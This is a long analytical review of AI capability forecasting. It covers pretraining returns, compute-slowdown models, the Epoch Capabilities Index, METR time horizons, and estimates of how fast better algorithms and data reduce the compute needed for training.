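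Chips were also scarce. According to You's estimates, OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Its total spending on research and development compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore shows that a company can find a better use for its compute than a larger final training run, but it does not show that larger runs no longer help.

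### Returns to pretraining in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, renewed interest in large pretraining runs. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, with that of a model released two months earlier. Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that better or larger pretraining was a major cause and that the model was trained with around 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You had not expected a run of that size until 2027.

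The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Anthropic credited human research but withheld the details, and nobody outside the company knows how much compute was used to train Mythos. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the earlier trend. Leaked information described Mythos as part of a new, larger tier of models, so its size could explain both its lead and the return to trend, but other explanations also fit.

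In November, OpenAI provided more direct evidence by publishing the loss on code kept out of training for its base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for an unreleased model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, regards the measurements as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining is still improving. They are strong evidence against the claim that base models stopped getting better at predicting text after GPT-4. However, OpenAI plotted loss against date instead of compute, so the graph can't separate the effects of larger runs from those of better data and methods. It also covers only code, where developers have invested heavily.

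Sceptics can accept all this and still doubt that compute will drive progress as it did before. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The largest models were often not the best. Grok 4 and Meta's very large Llama 4 Behemoth were not clearly better than smaller rivals. Sceptics argue that recent gains came from better methods and from RL, whose compute started from a small base and cannot keep growing so fast. They add that each further reduction in loss now costs more, just as public text is running out and investment is becoming harder to increase.

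Defenders of scaling reply that these comparisons confuse the effect of model size with the effect of training skill. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result with Grok, while other companies put more effort into better algorithms. Better training methods and larger models can add to each other's gains, as in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, where models with better pretraining gained more from RL. Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer at OpenAI, argued that pretraining was only on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out. The measurements from 2026 favour the view that pretraining still brings worthwhile gains, though the sceptics have the better case on how long compute can grow at its old rate.

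### What slower compute growth would do to forecasts

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how a slowdown would affect the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. Over time this gives:

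growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + k × growth of experimental compute)

Growth here means the rate at which a quantity's logarithm increases, so slowing from fourfold to twofold a year halves growth. The constant e measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, and k measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experiments. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth is proportional to that rate.

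With two estimates from the paper, e = 0.454 and k = 0.95, fourfold growth in compute doubles the time horizon about every 7 months, and twofold growth doubles it about every 14. A task length two doublings away when the slowdown begins is reached 14 months late, and one six doublings away is reached about three and a half years late. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate.

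Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. Models would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. They also tested the assumption that e stays constant, using models of different sizes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope fitted the data well, but the data showed signs of diminishing returns at the top of the range. Allowing for these lengthened the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

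These results depend heavily on the assumption that experiments, rather than researchers, limit algorithmic progress. METR, which developed the time horizon, was less pessimistic in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expecting extra investment in algorithms to offset part of a compute slowdown. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, halving compute growth still cut the time horizon's growth by about 45%. The finding that some efficiency gains depend on scale also suggests that better algorithms would not fully make up for slower compute growth.

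AI systems that do research could change this more than extra human staff could. The main model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more chips. In an informal survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company estimated that it sped up overall progress less than twofold, partly because researchers still needed compute to test ideas. This supports the view that compute is a bottleneck for now, though both figures are rough.

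The dates in the forecast are already out of date. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the time horizon has doubled roughly every three months since 2024. The horizon was about 12 hours in February 2026, and at that pace it would reach a working month, about 166 hours, in early 2027. Compute growth alone can't explain the faster doubling, since the leading companies' spending on compute has grown only three- to fourfold a year. New training methods may have made models gain more from each unit of compute, in which case the constants fitted to 2018–2025 are too low. The central prediction, that capability growth would slow in proportion to compute growth, remains untested because the leading companies' compute is still growing quickly.

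## Extrapolating capability scores over time

The forecasts by Whitfill and colleagues require estimates of how fast compute will grow and how strongly capability responds to it. Many forecasters skip both estimates and instead plot a measure of capability against models' release dates, fit a line and extend it.

Extrapolating scores over time needs no information that companies keep secret, and past scores already reflect earlier changes in method. But a line fitted to dates holds only while the causes of progress together produce the same rate of improvement. The method also needs a measure that stays informative for many years, and most benchmarks become too easy long before that.

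### Placing all models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around short-lived benchmarks by combining many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical method behind it. Each model has one number for its ability, and each benchmark has one for its difficulty. The predicted score is:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

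Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a third model shares a test with each of them. In the invented example below, α is 1 for both tests and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. The old model took only the easy test, and the new model only the hard one.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
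| New | not taken | 73% | 4 |

The middle model's 88% on the easy test gives it an ability of 2. Its 27% on the hard test then gives that test a difficulty of 3, and the new model's 73% on the same test gives it an ability of 4. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for the old model on the hard test and about 98% for the new one on the easy test.

Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

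The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty of one benchmark at 0 and its slope at 1. The published ECI uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Judging by those two models, one unit on the paper's scale equals roughly 24 ECI points.

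A single number hides differences between skills. For example, the formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a programming benchmark and the scores of Google's Gemini models on a benchmark that involves images. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the OpenAI model an overall ECI of 166, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. That six-point difference equals about five months of progress at the recent rate.

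### A forecast for 2028

Ho and colleagues estimated models' ability without using dates or compute figures, yet the ability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time. It rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line for three years gave an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

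To give that number some meaning, they converted it into a time horizon. Across models with both measurements, they found:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with a direct measurement of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The forecast for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

Because the conversion is exponential, small differences in ability become large differences in task length. The paper gives the expected three-year gain as 1.65 units in one place and 1.8 in another. Using the larger figure would make the forecast task length about 74% longer. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive because it would be too high if compute grew more slowly and might be too low if AI research were automated.

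The linear extrapolation has held up so far. At 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 ECI points, the best score would have risen from 150 in August 2025 to about 164 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 that month.

### How a change of slope spoiled earlier forecasts

A forecaster using the same method two years earlier would have done much worse. Epoch AI fitted one line to the ten models without reasoning training that set records between March 2023 and February 2025, and another to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the other line. It also starts higher, at 137.3 in mid-September 2024, when the other line was at 132.6. The arrival of reasoning models therefore brought a one-off gain equal to about nine months of earlier progress, as well as a faster rate afterwards.

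Suppose a forecaster in September 2024 had started from o1-mini's score of 136.6 and added 6 points a year. o1-mini was one of the first reasoning models. The forecast for September 2026 would have been about 149. Extending the older trend line, without the one-off gain, would have given about 145.

| Method | Forecast for September 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Older line extended | 145 | −21 |
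| Older slope, starting from o1-mini | 149 | −17 |
| Newer line, fitted to models up to June 2026 | 165 | −1 |
| GPT-6 Astra's score | 166 | |

If scores had risen 6 points a year from o1-mini's, no model would have matched GPT-6 Astra until 2029. The newer line was far more accurate, but it was extrapolated only three months ahead. Its 90% prediction interval, from 162.0 to 170.8, accounts for measurement error and the models' scatter around the line, but not for another change in slope like the one that made the earlier forecasts badly wrong.

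These comparisons mix two versions of the index, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the 1 September data and 162 in Lee's later comparison. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis and 153.1 in the September data. Shifts of about a point are small compared with an error of 17, but they are as large as the newer line's error, so its near-perfect result is partly luck.

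Analysts agree more on the size of the acceleration than on its date. Using data from December 2021 onward, Epoch AI found that scores rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. Ho and colleagues also put the break in spring 2024, several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and found that the rate almost doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and a few record-setting models can shift the estimated date considerably.

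Ho and colleagues also tested how soon their method would detect an acceleration in simulated data. It typically detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so an apparent change of slope needs support from other evidence.

### Lines, curves and a steady index at Google

A sharp bend is only one way to describe the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results, mainly those of the following six months. On three measures, the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well.

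The choice between a straight line and an accelerating curve makes little difference to a six-month forecast but a great deal to a five-year one. If progress now follows a steeper straight line, the ECI will keep gaining about 14 points a year. If progress is still accelerating, the yearly gains will grow, and one of the curves Epoch AI tried goes to infinity at a fixed date. The existing data aren't enough to tell which is right.

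The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their RL on such restricted conditions. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to RL.

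According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind said in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. The steady rise is consistent with the ECI, which has also followed a straight line since late 2024. It suggests that AI-written code had not yet accelerated progress, at least at one leading company. A month later, however, the laboratory's chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

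### METR's time horizon

An ECI score has meaning only in comparison with other models' scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. Its March 2025 paper combined two existing collections of tasks with 66 new, shorter ones, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is:

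chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the model succeeds on half of two-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. The formula has the same form as the one used for the ECI, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of a difficulty estimated from AI scores.

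The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work unattended. On tasks they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people. The human completion times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time. A 50% success rate seldom means a 50% chance on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

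From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026), possibly accelerating to a doubling every four months in 2024. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

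That result allows a simple test of the two rates available in March 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour. Twenty months passed between then and November 2026, so the forecasts are:

7-month doubling: 1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

4-month doubling: 1 hour × 2^(20/4) = 32 hours

The four-month rate would have reached the reported 27 hours about a month too early, while the seven-month rate would not have reached it until December 2027. A forecaster in 2025 had to choose between a long record and a short recent one, and the recent one gave the better forecast. This won't always be true, since a short record can just as easily reflect a few unusual models.

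The new figures don't lie on a single line either. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, whereas a doubling every 3.6 months would have produced about 47 hours. A fitted line doesn't have to pass through the first and last points, and these two also come from different sets of tasks.

### When the tasks run out

METR has to keep changing its task set because models outgrow it. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the remaining ones provide little evidence of whether it could complete tasks two or ten times longer.

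Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. The task set METR introduced in January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR acknowledged that the trend depended somewhat on its choice of tasks.

Comparing individual results can therefore be badly misleading. The horizon rose from about 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 in November. The first figure has such a wide interval, and the second comes from a new task set, so the apparent lengthening of the doubling time to about eight months is not evidence of a slowdown. The choice of starting figure does affect forecasts, though. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working month of 166 hours around September 2027, several months later than the forecast of early 2027 based on the February figure.

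METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks, a bias that could make the doubling time wrong too.

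Each doubling may also not represent an equal amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models had passed through this range by March 2025, so the trend before then may partly reflect the choice of tasks, and the same multiple since then represents a larger improvement.

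Saturated tests cause similar trouble for the ECI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. In the ECI's formula, raising a score from 98% to 99.9% takes as large an increase in ability as raising it from 50% to 95%, so a few flawed questions can distort the estimate. Ho and colleagues found that the method also tends to overestimate the difficulty of new, very hard tests when nearly all models score close to zero.

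Scores also depend on the software around the model. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% with its standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. If evaluators change setups between models, the trend in scores can steepen even when the models are improving no faster than before.

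### Benchmarks and open-ended work

These measures all mostly use tasks with answers that a program can check. METR notes that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people, background knowledge and results that are hard to score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

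METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI found a similar gap that month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though their ECI scores are about equal. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. The tasks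 came from a single organisation, but the 17-point difference shows that a benchmark index can be a poor predictor of performance on a particular job.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that there is a very large gap between time horizons inferred from ECI scores and figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available in September 2026, Naam inferred a horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

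The ratio is less certain than it looks. Naam's 26.7 hours comes from converting ECI scores rather than from METR's own tests. METR's 27 hours is a figure for 50% reliability, and the similarity between the two numbers is a coincidence. Real work also includes tasks nobody could complete as described. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which could make its measured horizon very short. These objections would still have to account for a very large difference.

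How much the gap matters to a forecast depends on whether it is growing. If horizons on real work are a hundredth as long as those on benchmarks but double just as fast, every 3.6 months, they lag by about two years. A forecaster could then extrapolate the benchmark trend and add about two years to the dates. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, the lag would keep growing, and the benchmark trend would be a poor guide to when AI can do a given job. However, four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

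## How fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed

Forecasters can extrapolate a capability score without knowing why scores rise. But to predict what happens if compute growth slows, or how soon a smaller company can match today's best model, they need to know how much of the rise comes from better methods. Researchers measure this as software progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. The fourth premise of the forecasting argument is that this fall continues at a roughly steady rate.

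Published estimates of how fast the compute needed falls range from less than twofold a year to about 60-fold a year. Some of that spread is noise, but researchers have also used the term "algorithmic progress" for different things they measured.

### Two methods of measurement

The more direct method is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in OpenAI's 2020 study of training efficiency. They retrained well-known open-source models and, as Ho and colleagues recount, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Efficiency improved faster in translation, where a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute, a reduction of nearly fourfold a year.

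With more models, researchers can fit a trend line. For a chosen score, they take each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, plot compute over time on a logarithmic scale, and fit a line through the points. The method needs few assumptions, but each line usually depends on only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that, taken literally, this pair implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year.

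The alternative is to fit one formula, including a term for the date, to many models. This uses the inefficient models as well as the record-setting ones, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the formula.

### The eight-month halving time

Ho and colleagues applied the formula method to language models in their 2024 study. They started from the Chinchilla formula, in which loss depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. They then replaced both with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

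effective N = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model appeared, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the rates at which researchers learn to use parameters and data more efficiently. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. If g were 0.35 and h were 0.64, the halving time would be 0.7 years, or 8.4 months.

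The team gathered data on more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. Only 231 had all the information the formula needs, and the main analysis used at most three from any one paper. They measured performance by how well each model predicted text from standard collections, such as WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by checking how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

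In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is about a 2.7-fold reduction per year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6. The researchers also split the data at different years to test whether the pace had changed. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, but other splits showed little difference, so they found no strong evidence of an acceleration.

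At this rate, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. In a separate calculation of what caused the improvement in predictions, more compute and data accounted for 60% to 95% of it.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000 figure because they never observed a saving of even 10,000-fold in their data. Later models also tended to have more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms and data from the effect of added compute. The formula can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. It also assumes that an innovation helps small and large training runs equally, though the researchers thought some innovations probably did not.

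The formula also treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date, a problem that Anson Ho, the study's first author, later described for Epoch AI. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. Ho called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Later estimates and why they differ

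Later researchers used benchmark scores instead of loss, partly because loss on a fixed text misses most of what developers gain after pretraining. Ho and colleagues did so in the 2025 paper that set out the method behind the ECI. They assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in one generation share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

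The estimate depends heavily on which Llama models are used to set k. Using Llama 2 alone gives about fourfold a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20-fold. If extra compute appears to help less, the formula attributes more of the improvement to better methods. Four models in each generation were too few to determine which value was right.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and drew a separate trend line for each of a dozen score thresholds. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. An average weighted by Scher's own judgement of which thresholds were most informative gave 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60×.

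| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x | Formula fitted to loss, pretraining only |
| Amodei, January 2025 | about 4x | none given | Informed guess |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3x | 2x to 40x | Formula, mostly pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6x | 1x to 50x | Formula fitted to benchmark ability, without distilled models |
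| Scher, 2025 | 16x to 60x measured, 20x as best guess | 2x to 200x | Lines through the cheapest-to-train models |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x | Judgement covering all stages of training |

The ranges do not all mean the same thing. Those for Scher's and Anson Ho's guesses are 80% intervals based on judgement, while the 2025 paper's range comes from comparing Llama generations. Using updated data, Epoch AI also gives a much wider interval for the 2024 study, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

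Much of the gap between the 2024 study's estimate and Scher's comes from differences in what they cover. The 2024 study covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Scher's covers models from 2023 to 2025, including reasoning models, which score higher partly because they use more compute when they answer. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But it wrote so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run.

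Scher also measures "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat what somebody has already done. This does not necessarily happen at the same speed as progress at the frontier. Followers know that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. A company trying to surpass every existing model has none of these advantages.

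Noise also biases the line method towards high estimates. Because the method selects the model with the least compute at each score, a compute estimate that is too low can set the trend, while one that is too high is usually excluded. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. Scher's individual lines gave rates from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest began with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold about a week later with far less compute. That difference can't be due to algorithmic progress made within the week.

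One critic replied that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, accounted for the result. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16-fold while the weighted average fell only to 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered. The critic expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold over the next year, close to Scher's 20-fold.

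A simple comparison by Epoch AI gives a lower figure, progress of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, and Epoch AI inferred the rate from the usual relation between compute and MMLU scores.

Anson Ho's tenfold guess also covers post-training, and Ho said it might change from day to day. Ho's range for compute savings over three years is eightfold to more than 100,000-fold.

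### Removing innovations one at a time

These estimates of progress are based on finished models. Gundlach and colleagues instead tried to find the innovations responsible by training small models. They built a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

Most components had little effect on training efficiency. Changes to the learning-rate schedule improved it by a factor of less than 1.05, a newer activation function (the rule by which each unit turns its input into an output) by 1.17, and a better way of encoding each token's position in the text by 1.44. The largest gains, about 1.87 each, came from rescaling signals earlier in each layer and from a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

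These gains don't multiply in the way forecasters often assume. The results of reverting four components separately implied that the modern version should be 3.43 times as efficient, but when the team reverted all four together, it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may perform worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts no longer fit it, so the test exaggerates how much better the modern engine is.

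At this small scale, all the tested changes combined, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, made training about 8 times as efficient. The team then multiplied this by estimates from other papers of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The result was a total gain of about 76 times. The 2024 study implied a gain of 22,000 times, which is nearly 300 times as large.

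### Gains that grow with compute

Much of the shortfall probably arises because some innovations help large models far more than small ones. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can compare each token directly with earlier ones. In the first version of their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A later revision raised the 6.3 to 7.9.

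The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because their scaling exponents differ. In the revised fits, the part of the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. On a log-log graph, the two lines spread apart as compute increases. Most other innovations shifted the line without noticeably changing its slope.

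Chinchilla's correction to Kaplan's recipe also saves more compute at larger budgets, because the recipe's imbalance between model size and data grew with the budget. By the formula in the paper, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the compute budget for 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and all the scale-independent changes together by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Much of the measured progress could therefore have come from training ever larger models with two old ideas, rather than from a steady supply of new ones.

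A 6.5-fold gap to the 2024 estimate remains. Better data, better tokenisation or many small innovations might explain it, but a small error in the slopes could too. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the LSTM curve extends more than five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the curves are held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP and the difference between their exponents varies by up to 25% either way, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The central figure has already changed, as Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930 in their 2026 conference abstract.

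The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well and nobody has put the same effort into LSTMs. On the other hand, the list of scale-dependent changes may be too short. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, with the advantage still growing in both. There is good evidence that some gains depend on scale, but exactly what share of them do is very uncertain.

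### The case that most progress is better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks forecasters use "algorithmic progress" as a label for whatever gains compute doesn't explain, and that most of those gains come from better training data. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages. Developers now filter and rewrite text, generate synthetic examples and pay experts to write problems and solutions in the fields they want models to master. Millidge argues that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, mainly because it was trained on more data, and on data much closer to the tasks people test.

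Spending patterns support the data explanation. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, a training-data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion. The explanation would also make fast progress less puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress implies about a millionfold gain in efficiency, and their designs don't seem different enough to account for a gain that large.

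Millidge suggested testing the idea by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a small experiment of this kind in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe and a public dataset, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on one fixed text, which would favour whichever dataset most resembled that text.

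At the largest compute budget, over six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newest recipe on the newest data was about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe on 2019 data, a gain of 1.57-fold a year. This is well below the 44-fold gain found by multiplying the two separate gains. As with the components of the Transformer, multiplying gains measured separately overstates the gain from using them together.

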